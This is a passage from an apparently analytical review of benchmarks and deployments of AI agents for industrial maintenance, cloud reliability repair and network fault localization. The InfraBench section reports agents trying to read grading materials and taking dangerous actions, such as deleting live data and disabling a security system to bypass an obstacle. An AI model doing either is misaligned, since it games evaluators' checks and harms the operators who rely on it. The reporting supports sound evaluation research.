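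The contest came closest to the first and third tests. A factory would care most about the second, and the type of equipment seems to matter a great deal. In PHMForge, one of the benchmarks the proposal draws on, success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors. The agents could still have ranked in the same order on both, though.

Predictive validity is a property of a set of tasks, so ranking individual agents requires another formula. The proposed score for an agent is

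PV = α · (mean score) − β · (variation in its rank across the three tests) − γ · (spread of its scores across scenarios)

where α, β and γ are weights still to be chosen. An agent loses points if its rank jumps around or if it does well on some scenarios and badly on others.

The last term needs more work. It uses the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If scenarios are simply passed or failed, an agent that passes 60% of them has a range of 1 and receives the full penalty, while an agent that fails 80% has a range of 0 and receives none. The formula is also somewhat circular, because it includes results from the tests and its authors plan to choose the weights so that it predicts the rankings in two of them. A fair trial of the formula would need a further set of tasks.

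To their credit, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues say in advance what would prove them wrong. They will publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't meet these conditions:

1. The correlation between the original and new rankings is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of random splits, one of the top three agents drops out of the top five.
3. Agents with higher average scores tend to have less stable ranks (a correlation above 0.2).
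4. The top ten by predictive validity differs from the top ten by average score, with an overlap below 0.85. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

The fourth condition is easy to meet because replacing a single agent is enough. If the lists share nine agents, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

A deeper problem with the first condition is that noise alone can satisfy it. If the true order of the agents is identical on both sets of tasks, but the measured scores on each set correlate only 0.8 with the agents' true abilities, the two sets of measured scores will correlate at about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues count the contest's −0.13 as partial support for their first condition, and its interval lies entirely below 0.85. But that result could mean either that the agents generalized differently or that 11 questions measured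 them badly. Running the same agents again on the same questions would help to separate the two explanations, because a ranking that changes between runs on the same questions can't be expected to match a ranking on different ones.

The researchers had not yet run the experiment when they published the proposal. They plan to run a pilot first, and will scale back their claim if it shows a correlation above 0.95 between random halves of the benchmark for all three agent designs.

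### Where rankings do hold

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Ndzomga examined whether a small selection of tasks could stand in for a full benchmark, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. The study tested the selections on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks, including newer agents and ones with unfamiliar harnesses.

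With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between the selection and the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest test but as little as 54% in others. The order was also more reliable than the scores in the biased robot simulators described earlier.

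However, the tasks in each selection came from the benchmark they were used to predict, and counted towards its full score. Ndzomga varied the agents and harnesses but not the kinds of tasks. A study cited by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues gives better evidence about new kinds of tasks. It compared rankings across six benchmarks and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. Rankings therefore seem to hold fairly well when the harness changes, but much less reliably when the tasks change.

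Ndzomga's results also help explain the contest. The most reliable selections used tasks solved in 30% to 70% of attempts, since a task that nearly everyone passes or fails can't separate good agents from bad ones. By that standard, only three of the contest's 11 public scenarios and two of its 11 hidden ones were useful for ranking. When Ndzomga picked four tasks at random from a science-coding benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.36 and was sometimes negative.

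*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, November 2026) gave AI agents two hours to build a program that predicts, for example, how long a bearing will last. It then tested the program on bearings or other equipment that the agent had never seen. The test covers 24 datasets, and the score is the percentage by which the program's error is lower than a simple baseline's. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0, Kimi K3 39.7, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 36.1 and GPT-6 Luna 30.8.

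When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole test, no agent's average moved by more than 1.2 points and their ranking stayed the same. But on a single dataset, two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points. If these differences are independent, averaging over 24 datasets makes them about five times smaller. A company that tried these agents on only one type of machine could easily find that the worst one scored highest.

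Even this ranking might change on another 24 datasets. Astra and Luna both did much better on some machines than on others, so their 95% intervals are wide (32.4 to 53.8 for Astra and 19.4 to 43.1 for Luna). Astra also produced a program worse than the baseline in almost one run in ten, which matters more to a plant than its three-point lead over Kimi.

More scenarios would make contests like IBM's more informative, but experts spent 18 months developing the original 141. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) replaces scenarios written by hand with a generator based on engineering standards, and adds power transformers to the equipment covered. Like the private generator for power-engineering tasks, this one could supply new hidden cases for every round.

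### A maintenance agent in use

Even the hidden scenarios are very different from work in a factory. The agents used recorded data, so a wrong diagnosis never sent a technician to the wrong machine, and a missed fault never led to a chiller breakdown.

IBM has also put a maintenance agent called Condition Insight into use. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Ordinary software first summarizes an asset's meter readings and past work orders and lists the ways the asset might fail. A language model then explains the asset's condition, recommends actions and labels the asset as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate program assigns a label by fixed rules, and the system compares the two labels. The agent only advises people, who decide what to do.

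O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated it on about 1,500 assets of 16 classes at 14 sites, a far more varied set than the contest's. The model's label matched the rule-based one about 70% of the time with a basic prompt and about 90% of the time when the prompt stated the criteria. This agreement measures how well the model follows rules it has been given. If the rules don't detect a failing bearing, the model and the rule-based program can both wrongly label the machine normal. The solver and evaluator in the fault-location task shared an error in the same way.

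The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. A "substantial portion" of the assets fell into "Not Enough Data". If that portion were 60%, a program that gave every asset this label would agree with the rules 60% of the time. O'Donncha and colleagues reasonably see the label's frequent use as a sign of caution, but an agent that is cautious about most machines saves less work.

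Practitioners estimated that collecting and reviewing the data for one asset takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the agent produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. These figures exclude the time people need to check the summary, so the actual time saving is smaller by an unknown amount. For example, if checking takes ten minutes, a 25-minute job would still take about ten minutes.

*Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management*, by Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya of IBM, describes another deployed agent, which analyses events and manages work orders in large facilities. Nearly every agent in the contest failed at this kind of work. But the contest agents ran on an old model and a different set-up, so their failures don't show that the deployed agent fails too.

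Condition Insight shows that a company can fit a language model into real maintenance work at many sites, but not whether the advice is right, because O'Donncha and colleagues report no diagnostic accuracy, false-alarm rate or number of breakdowns avoided. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a sim-to-real gap or check whether a high rank in AssetOpsBench predicts useful advice. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to such outcomes either. Practitioners sometimes override Condition Insight, mostly because of local knowledge or planned changes. Counting those overrides and comparing them with what technicians later found in the machines would be an easy first step towards measuring its accuracy.

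## Repairing faults in test copies of cloud services

Cloud services are easier to experiment on than the chillers in the maintenance contest because they are software. Researchers can start a small but complete copy of an online shop, break it, let an agent try to repair it, and start a fresh copy for the next attempt.

Keeping cloud services running is called site reliability engineering (SRE). A large service consists of many small programs, called microservices, which each handle one task, such as logins, the shopping basket or payments. Most modern services run them under Kubernetes, a system that starts the programs, connects them and restarts them when they crash. When monitoring software raises an alert, the engineer on call has to work out what is wrong (diagnosis) and get the service working again (mitigation, or repair).

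Researchers test agents on this work by introducing a known fault into the copy, a method called fault injection. For example, they might change the network port that the user-account program listens on. Other programs keep calling the old port, their requests fail, and customers see errors on pages that seem unrelated to accounts. Since the researchers know what they broke, they can check both the agent's explanation and its repair.

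### From recorded logs to running copies

In earlier tests, a language model received the logs and measurements from a failure and had to identify the cause. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a paper on diagnosing Kubernetes faults, describes a shift from this kind of recorded data to running systems. With recorded data, the agent can't restart a program to see if the errors stop, and the evaluator can't tell whether a proposed repair would have worked.

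Even diagnosing faults, without repairing them, is still hard for language models. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, tested diagnosis on 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 microservices. According to Traversal, the company that created the benchmark with two universities, the best models named the right root cause 25% of the time, and models proposed an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents.

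Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, let agents work on a running copy of a cloud service and try repairs. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses in both. Most of their test problems involve one fault in an application, in an otherwise quiet system. AIOpsLab also splits each failure into four separately scored tasks (noticing it, locating it, explaining it and repairing it), although in practice an engineer's repair depends on the earlier diagnosis. In both benchmarks, the agent can see the programs that inject the faults and could "repair" the service by switching them off.

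ITBench also had a lenient evaluator. A script that only restarted programs over and over could pass 8 of its 18 repair problems (44%) without finding out what was wrong. For example, if a program leaks memory until it slows down and triggers an alert, a restart frees the memory and clears the alert, but the leak is still there and the program will slow down again. An evaluator that checks only the alert counts this as a repair.

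### SREGym: 90 problems with background noise

Clark and colleagues released SREGym in May 2026 to fix these weaknesses. It hides the fault injector from the agent and creates real defects, such as a wrong port number, that the agent must correct. Of its 90 problems, 34 come directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 43 put similar faults into other applications. The remaining 13 are new and include faulty disks and compound failures, in which several causes interact or occur together.

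One compound failure occurs in a hotel-booking service whose programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. The service receives 3,000 requests per second, which it can just handle. Then a brief shortage of processor time slows it down, every request times out, and the programs start retrying. In the worst case, 3,000 requests per second become 93,000 attempts. The retries keep the service overloaded even after the processor shortage ends, which engineers call a metastable failure.

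In another problem, two unrelated faults occur together. One stops a monitoring program that customers never see, and the other breaks a program that customers need, so the agent has to recognise which is more urgent.

SREGym can also add noise, meaning small disturbances that have nothing to do with the fault. Every five minutes it starts two, such as a crash in an unrelated program or a slow network connection, and each lasts two minutes.

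Two evaluators score each attempt. For the diagnosis, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's explanation with the true cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each about where the fault is, what it is, and what it affects. The agent needs at least seven yeses to pass. If it finds the right program but gets nothing right about what the fault is, it fails, because it can get six at most. For the repair, a program written for that problem checks that the fault is gone and the service has recovered.

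The diagnosis evaluator agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Agreement was 85 when GPT-5.4 was the judge instead, and 88 with Kimi K2.5. Diagnosis scores from different studies could therefore differ by several points just because the studies used different judges.

Each agent attempted every problem three times under each condition. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without noise first, then the result with noise.

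| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis success ranges from 38.1% to 72.6%, and repair success from 40.4% to 78.5%. Stratus, an agent built for site reliability engineering that can undo a failed repair and try again, had the highest repair rate. In nearly a quarter of its noise-free runs with Sonnet, it repaired the service after submitting a wrong diagnosis. Agents did this by applying a standard remedy for the symptom or by trying something else when they noticed that the failure persisted. Such a repair restores the service for customers,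 but engineers who relied on the agent's diagnosis to prevent another outage would fix the wrong problem.

Noise lowered diagnosis success by about ten points for three of the four combinations. Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to settle on the first plausible anomaly they see, which may be noise. In some runs an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit its first theory. Noise had almost no effect on repair, except for Stratus with Sonnet, which lost 17 points and often ran out of time.

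### Disks, retry storms and newer runs

Agents did much worse on the 13 new problems than on those from older benchmarks. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault in 63.7% of attempts on the older problems and 17.9% on the new ones. The same rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex.

These figures can't show how much harder faults below the application layer are, because the 13 problems include compound failures as well as hardware and operating-system faults. They are also imprecise. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 attempts without noise and 19 of 39 with it. Noise is unlikely to make failures easier to solve, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

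In one case, a faulty disk intermittently returns read errors, and the databases that use it crash. In nine noise-free runs by three agents, no diagnosis got more than two of the nine possible yeses. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and Stratus and Claude Code never proposed checking the disk. In the metastable failures, agents usually found the bad setting in the application but almost never the limit on memory or processing power that kept the service close to collapse. They sometimes restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the programs.

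These agents ran on models from early 2026. In October, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) from the SREGym team published *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, which describes a system with no language-model agent. Ordinary code collects evidence from the broken service and summarizes it. A cheap model called Jev, which can only choose from options it is given, then picks the likely cause and the best evidence for it. The system diagnosed 16 of 21 faults correctly in all five attempts and failed on the other five faults every time.

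The system's success rate of 76.2% can't be compared directly with Claude Code's 72.6%, because the faults and the judging model were different and the system makes no repairs. But a diagnosis typically took 14.6 seconds, and all 105 diagnoses cost about $0.15 in Jev fees. The system's code, rather than Jev, did much of the diagnosis. In one case, a hidden rule had cut a program's memory to a sixteenth of the intended amount, and the code found the mismatch before Jev received any data. A utility or cloud company might therefore gain more from better evidence collection than from a stronger model.

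*Exo* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own tools of this kind. After practising on 21 SREGym incidents, it diagnosed 20 new ones in a median of 53 seconds instead of 81, with similar accuracy. The new incidents involved the same families of faults in different applications, so the tools carried over between applications, though only within the simulator.

### SRE-Marathon: sixty faults in an hour

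In SREGym, the agent knows there is an incident and can give it full attention. An engineer on call often has to work out from a stream of alerts whether there is one incident, several or none. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents a continuous test built around this problem.

Each run injects about sixty faults over an hour, at an increasing rate, into one of three applications with 11 to 41 services, then adds none for the next half hour. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test removes it. About six faults are active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak. Some are faulty code or configuration changes that passed the usual automatic tests, as happens in real companies.

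The agent gets no incident tickets. Every 120 seconds, the test starts the agent with the full list of past alerts and its own saved notes. The agent then has 110 seconds to read logs, report incidents and make changes. Grouping the alerts is hard because faults overlap. In one application, 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

Ordinary code computes the score from the recorded run:

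score = 100 · (1 − d/2) · (average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3)

For each fault, a is 1 if the agent assigned at least one of the fault's alerts to a matching incident, b is 1 if it named the exact service and component at fault, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault before the test removed it. Each is 0 otherwise. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, d is 1 and the whole score is halved.

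An agent earns (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or two thirds of a point, for a fault it groups and locates but never repairs. An agent that did this for all 60 faults would score 66.7 without repairing anything, while an agent that fully handled 20 faults and missed the other 40 would score 33.3.

| Method | Score, Kimi K2.5 | Faults repaired, Kimi K2.5 | Score, GPT-5.6 Luna | Faults repaired, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
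| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 1.7% | 31.3 | 1.7% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 0% | 25.9 | 0% |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 0.6% | 16.3 | 0% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 0% | 8.2 | 0% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 0% | 21.0 | 0% |
| COCA | 19.6 | 2.3% | 28.0 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code | 13.4 | 0% | 14.3 | 0% |
| Codex | 8.1 | 1.1% | 20.4 | 2.3% |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 | 0% | 8.3 | 0% |

The tenth method, Runbook, uses no language model. It looks up each alert in a fixed table and restarts, scales up or rolls back the program concerned. It scored 33.5, higher than every language-model method except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, and it had the highest repair rate, 2.4%. That rate represents only about four repaired faults across three runs, too few to rank the methods by repair rate.

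The best score, 41.3, includes almost no credit for repairs. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent took one fault through all three stages, which added about 0.2 points to its average. ORBIT earned nearly all its points by grouping alerts, which ordinary code did before the alerts reached the model. ORBIT never repaired anything, but a buyer who looked only at the total score could easily mistake it for a mediocre repair agent.

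Most methods attempted repairs, usually on the right service but with the wrong remedy. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, spent 44 of the 46 actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5 on faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified the service with a bad software version but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before rolling back to the previous version. The test removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect.

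Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed or slow customer requests with the number in a run where nobody intervened. RAG, which makes one plan per invocation, increased the number by about 50% with Kimi K2.5. OpsMem reduced it by 23% with GPT-5.6 Luna, although OpsMem repaired no faults. These figures are somewhat uncertain because each application had only one run without intervention. Even ORBIT, which never changed the system, differed from that baseline by 7% with Kimi K2.5. Results also depend on the choice of faults, as ReAct's score on one application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 over three different schedules.

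### Did realism cause the fall?

Agents repaired 40% to 79% of the faults in SREGym and at most 2.4% in SRE-Marathon. Tian and colleagues attribute SREGym's high scores to a much simplified model of real operations. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the gap in scores does not show that agents can repair faults only in unrealistically easy tests.

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
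| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Faults | 90 problems, usually one fault each | About 60 per run, drawn from a catalogue of 700 |
| Time available | Up to 30 minutes per problem | 4 to 12 minutes per fault, in turns of 110 seconds |
| Correct diagnosis | Seven of nine questions, judged by a language model | Exact match with the service and component |
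| Tools for Codex and Claude Code | Command line | 19 supplied tools, no command line |

Time alone could explain much of the fall. Kimi K2.5 is the only model in both benchmarks. In SREGym, Stratus with Kimi K2.5 took an average of 22 minutes per repair attempt, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. Most SRE-Marathon faults would have been gone long before then. Agents in SREGym also ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything, whereas ReAct in SRE-Marathon gets ten steps per turn and starts a new conversation each turn.

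SRE-Marathon also scores diagnoses differently from SREGym. It uses exact matching, so an agent that describes the right cause in different words gets no credit. Clark and colleagues avoided exact matching in SREGym because they had often seen it reject correct answers. The best location rate of 49% in SRE-Marathon therefore can't show that diagnosis was harder there than in SREGym.

SRE-Marathon also produces faults at an unrealistically high rate. Tian and colleagues deliberately set the number of faults above that of a typical production hour to stress the agents, so a service of 11 programs develops a new fault every minute. Some of the fall may therefore come from this unusually high fault rate.

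The best evidence on this comes from shorter runs with ReAct and Kimi K2.5, in which Tian and colleagues injected only five or ten faults and left each one in place until the end. ReAct repaired 50% of the faults in the five-fault runs, 18% in the ten-fault runs and 0.6% in the full runs. The short runs also had no tickets, so the lack of tickets can't by itself have reduced repairs to almost nothing. With five faults, Kimi K2.5 repaired about the same share as it had with Stratus in SREGym. The drop from five faults to ten suggests that load matters even when faults stay open, though the particular faults differed. Tian and colleagues point out that the short and full runs also differed in hardware, software version and the interval between turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate load.

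SREGym's noise test is the only one here that changed one realistic feature and kept the rest fixed. Adding noise lowered most agents' diagnosis scores by about ten points but usually lowered their repair scores very little. Other realistic features could have larger effects, but nobody has measured them separately.

An experiment that isolated realism would use one set of faults, with the same models, harnesses, tools and evaluators throughout. It would vary three things independently:

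- whether the agent receives a ticket or only alerts
- whether faults occur one at a time or overlap
- whether each fault lasts 10 minutes or 60

This gives eight conditions, and each fault should appear in all of them so that researchers can compare an agent's success with and without each feature. They would need several random schedules, given how much ReAct's score varied. If the repair rate fell sharply only when faults were both overlapping and short-lived, the cause would be workload and time pressure. If removing the ticket alone made it fall sharply, agents would have a more basic problem with recognising incidents. A ninth condition should use the fault rate recorded at a real company, since only that would show how the agent might cope with an ordinary shift.

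The experiment should also include stronger models. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because both are cheap, and they acknowledge that more capable models exist.

### Repairs that leave work or damage behind

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in August and revised in October, does include newer models. It tests whether an agent with full administrator rights finishes a repair properly and avoids damage along the way. Its 12 tasks include restoring a database, replacing failed storage and turning a physical server back on remotely. Some run on real machines because a software copy can't reproduce a power failure faithfully.

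Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model, with three attempts per task. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind SREGym's highest scores, Claude Code completed 36.1% perfectly. SREGym's results from early 2026 may therefore considerably understate what newer models can do, though the tasks are different. Gao and colleagues also caution that a lower score on one benchmark doesn't show that it is harder than another unless someone runs a matched comparison.

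The checks fall into three groups. Agents passed 91.5% of the functional checks, which test whether the service works again. They passed 80.9% of the durability checks, which test, for example, whether the repair survives a restart. An agent can correct a network setting on a running machine without saving it, so the fault returns at the next reboot. Agents passed only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which cover tasks such as removing leftover files or closing the incident record.

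The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks. One recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a security registry. Good attempts restored the service and passed 14 of 15 checks but left the incident marked as open. Only one of 54 attempts closed it. A failure this common should be inspected, like the unanimous failures in the power-engineering benchmark, because agents can't be expected to follow a local procedure they haven't been told about. On the other task, agents passed 44% of the cleanup checks.

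The scoring formula makes this one omission lower an agent's score heavily. Each check has a weight of (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of attempts that passed it, so weights range from 0.1 for a check that everyone passes to 1.1 for one that nobody passes. Fable 5 averaged only 0.50 on the university task. The weighting helps to separate strong agents, but it reflects how rarely agents passed a check, not how much harm the omission would cause.

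Some agents did damage while investigating. In one task, a database has unsaved changes in a separate recovery file, and opening the database can erase them, so an experienced engineer would copy the files first. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made a mistake of this kind in at least one attempt. Because the harm comes from an ordinary diagnostic command, a safeguard that blocks only obviously dangerous commands wouldn't prevent it.

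Gao and colleagues also had a language model review suspicious commands from 515 recorded attempts, and it flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Twenty-two were attempts to find or read the grading materials, a shortcut like those in the audits described earlier. The other five were dangerous actions, including deleting live copies of data and switching off a security system on a whole group of servers to get around one obstacle. At most about 1% of attempts contained a flagged dangerous action, but the true rate could be higher because the logs were incomplete and the review may have missed some. For a company that handles thousands of incidents a year, even 1% would mean dozens of dangerous actions.

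This is one reason to give agents less authority in live use than they have in these tests. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues) describes an agent that Microsoft uses to troubleshoot incidents in its cloud databases. It learned from more than 1,300 past incidents and investigates new ones with queries that can read data but not change it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic to report that Claude is excellent at searching logs but still confuses correlation with causation. That is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the behaviour of the SREGym agents that settled on the first anomaly they saw. An agent that can only read data makes no repairs, so it has no live repair rate to compare with its score in a test copy. Live measurements therefore have to start with how often it finds the right fault.

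## Locating network faults in live operation at Alibaba Cloud

The agents in the previous section mostly worked on faults that researchers had planted. Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider, uses a language-model system called BiAn on its real network, where nobody knows in advance what has broken. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how BiAn works and reports two tests, one on past incidents and one during ten months of use.

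The network links 87 data centres in 29 regions. In a typical week, automatic rules repair 2,377 anomalies and another 202 go to human operators. For each of these incidents, an operator has to work out which device, such as a router, is at fault. This is difficult because a faulty device disturbs its neighbours, and they all raise alerts. The average incident generates 26.4 MB of alert data.

In one incident before BiAn was introduced, two routers, B2 and B3, kept losing their connections to a third. The operators first suspected a recent service update but ruled it out. They settled on B2 nearly 19 minutes after the first alert, ran a test to confirm it, and finished isolating it from the network about four minutes later. When the researchers gave BiAn the same alerts, it ranked B2 first and B3 second within 28 seconds.

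### From alerts to a ranked list

BiAn works in five steps:

1. The existing monitoring software selects six candidate devices by the number of alerts linked to each.
2. Small language models summarize each candidate's alerts, which come from 11 monitoring tools.
3. Small models also check each candidate for seven kinds of trouble, such as a drop in traffic or a connection that keeps failing and recovering. They follow procedures that operators have compiled over the years.
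4. A larger model compares the candidates and scores how likely each is to be the cause. The scores add up to 1.
5. If the scores don't clearly favour one device, BiAn drops the least suspicious candidates and scores the rest again, now also using a map of their connections and a timeline of their alerts.

BiAn decides whether to run the fifth step by computing the entropy of the scores, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each device's score. The entropy is zero if one device has a score of 1 and the others have 0, and highest if all six have the same score.

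A language model's output varies from run to run, so BiAn runs the fifth step three times and averages each device's ranks instead of its scores. Suppose one device scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and another scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The second device has the higher average score because of one unusual run, but the first has the better average rank, so BiAn places it first.

The operator sees the ranked list, with explanations and links to the original alerts and to tools for further checks. The list takes up to 30 seconds to produce, so it is usually ready by the time the operator gets online. The operator then decides which device is at fault and what to do.

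Strictly speaking, BiAn isn't an agent, because its models follow fixed steps instead of choosing the next one. Wang and colleagues let the models choose in an early design, but switched to fixed steps after the models repeated actions, failed to stop, or collected so much text that their performance suffered.

### Replay on past incidents

In a replay test, researchers give a system the data saved from a past incident and compare its answer with the cause that engineers later established. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) credits a Microsoft study with first applying specially trained language models to cloud incident reports. That study scored answers by how closely they matched a reference in wording and meaning. BiAn's replay test has a clearer measure of success, because the system either names the faulty device or doesn't.

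Wang and colleagues replayed 357 incidents from a 17-month period. They compared BiAn with Hot Device, an in-house tool that picks the device with the most alerts.

| Result on past incidents | BiAn | Hot Device |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty device ranked first | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Faulty device in the top two | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Faulty device in the top three | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| Ranked first, when devices tied for most alerts | 97.1% | 70.5% |

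The 9.2% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is 9.2 percentage points, or about 33 more incidents out of 357. The error rate fell by two thirds, from 13.7% to 4.5%, which is too large a drop to be chance. But Hot Device is a very simple rule, and a script that also used which alerts were severe and which came first might have achieved some of this improvement without a language model.

Most of the replayed incidents were easy. BiAn was right in 95.7% of those that operators had originally solved within a minute, 92.9% of those that took one to five minutes, and a smaller share of the rest. Its overall accuracy of 95.5% is possible only if about nine in ten or more of the incidents were in the fastest group. The overall figure is therefore a poor measure of how BiAn performs in long investigations, where operators most need help. In high-risk incidents, its accuracy was below 90%.

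The sample is also selective. At 202 incidents a week, the network would have had roughly 15,000 in 17 months. The researchers chose 357 that they considered non-trivial and for which operators had confirmed a faulty device, so the sample excludes incidents whose cause remained unclear.

It is unclear how well BiAn does on incidents its designers haven't learned from. They refined it over many rounds, partly by having language models extract lessons from past incidents and add them to the prompts. In a separate experiment, they extracted lessons from 80% of the incidents and tested the new prompts on the other 20%, where accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.9%. That is well below 95.5%, but the experiment probably covered only the scoring step, so it doesn't settle the question.

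A replay can also give a system an unfair advantage by including information that nobody had at the time. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how they guard against this with a fault-finding agent at Meta. They withhold reports written after the incident, use saved responses from the monitoring tools where these exist, and restore the versions of the agent's instructions and records that were current when the alert arrived. Even then, a replay can't reproduce refused permissions, slow queries or the timing of a live incident.

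Ghosh and colleagues therefore use replay mainly to compare versions of a system. In one comparison, adding Diviner's harness to a Claude model raised its average score for finding the exact cause by 11 points (95% interval 3 to 20) and roughly halved its running time.

Replay suits BiAn better than it suits an agent like Diviner. BiAn always reads the same kinds of data, while an agent that chooses its own queries may request data that nobody saved. Even Alibaba's team had a similar problem when it decided to add the connection map and the timeline. The older logs lacked the necessary data, so the team had to wait for new incidents.

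One remedy is to rebuild the network instead of replaying its alerts. According to USENIX's *NSDI '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent's MirrorNet system reconstructs past states of its network second by second, including the traffic. In principle, an agent could use such a reconstruction to run checks that no engineer ran at the time.

### Ten months of use

The live test compared operators who had different tools. While the regular on-call operators stood ready to handle incidents, two "shadow" operators investigated in parallel, one with BiAn and the other with a variant of RCACopilot. RCACopilot is an earlier language-model tool that names a general category of cause but no device. (In what engineers usually call shadow operation, it is the agent's proposals that nobody carries out.)

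Wang and colleagues measured how long operators took from the start of an investigation to identify the cause and the faulty device. With BiAn, operators took 20.5% less time on average than in a fully manual investigation, and 55.2% less in high-risk incidents.

A strength of this design is that the assisted and manual investigations covered the same incidents, so a month of easier incidents would have shortened both. In a simple comparison of times before and after BiAn's introduction, the effect of easier incidents could have been confused with the effect of BiAn.

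The result is hard to judge because the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. The researchers tried to match the operators' expertise but acknowledge that the match was imperfect. If the manual times came from the on-call operators, as seems likely, those operators also had to inform affected departments and coordinate with colleagues, while a shadow operator could concentrate on the diagnosis. That might explain part of the time saved, but it can't explain all of it, because the operators with RCACopilot had the same advantage and were slower than those with BiAn, especially in riskier incidents.

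BiAn also changed during the ten months. The company always used its latest Qwen models, revised the prompts every few months and improved the selection of candidates, so that the six devices included the faulty one 99% of the time instead of 98%. The 20.5% is therefore an average over several versions of BiAn, while the replay tested a single version with Qwen2.5.

BiAn saved the most time in high-risk incidents, although its replay accuracy was lowest there. It takes about as long to analyse a severe incident as a minor one, while a manual investigation takes much longer for a severe incident. BiAn's ranking can still help when it puts the wrong device first, because the right one is often second or third.

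Cutting diagnosis time by a given percentage shortens the outage by a smaller percentage, because operators still need about two minutes to fix the problem after diagnosing it. If diagnosis takes eight minutes, cutting it by 55.2% shortens the outage from 10 minutes to 5.6, or by 44%. If diagnosis takes one minute, cutting it by 20.5% saves 12 seconds of a three-minute outage, or 7%.

The replay measured how often BiAn was right, while the live test measured how quickly people worked, so the two results can't be combined into a sim-to-real gap. To calculate one, Alibaba would need to record BiAn's first choice in each live incident before the operator decided, then compare it with the device that engineers later confirmed. The company already reviews incidents afterward, so this would probably take little extra work.

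### Why did BiAn work in use?

The most obvious explanation is that the task is narrow. BiAn chooses among six devices, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. It assumes that only one device is at fault, doesn't yet handle faults in the links between devices, and can't find a fault that triggers no alerts. An early design in which the models planned their own work failed, which also supports this explanation, although Wang and colleagues give no figures for that failure.

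BiAn and Hot Device had the same task, so the task's narrowness can't explain why BiAn did better. BiAn's fixed steps seem to matter more than the choice of model. With only the first round of scoring, accuracy was 87.2%, barely above Hot Device's, and the later steps raised it to 95.5%. Replacing Qwen2.5 with each of four other leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave accuracies between 93.2% and 95.7%.

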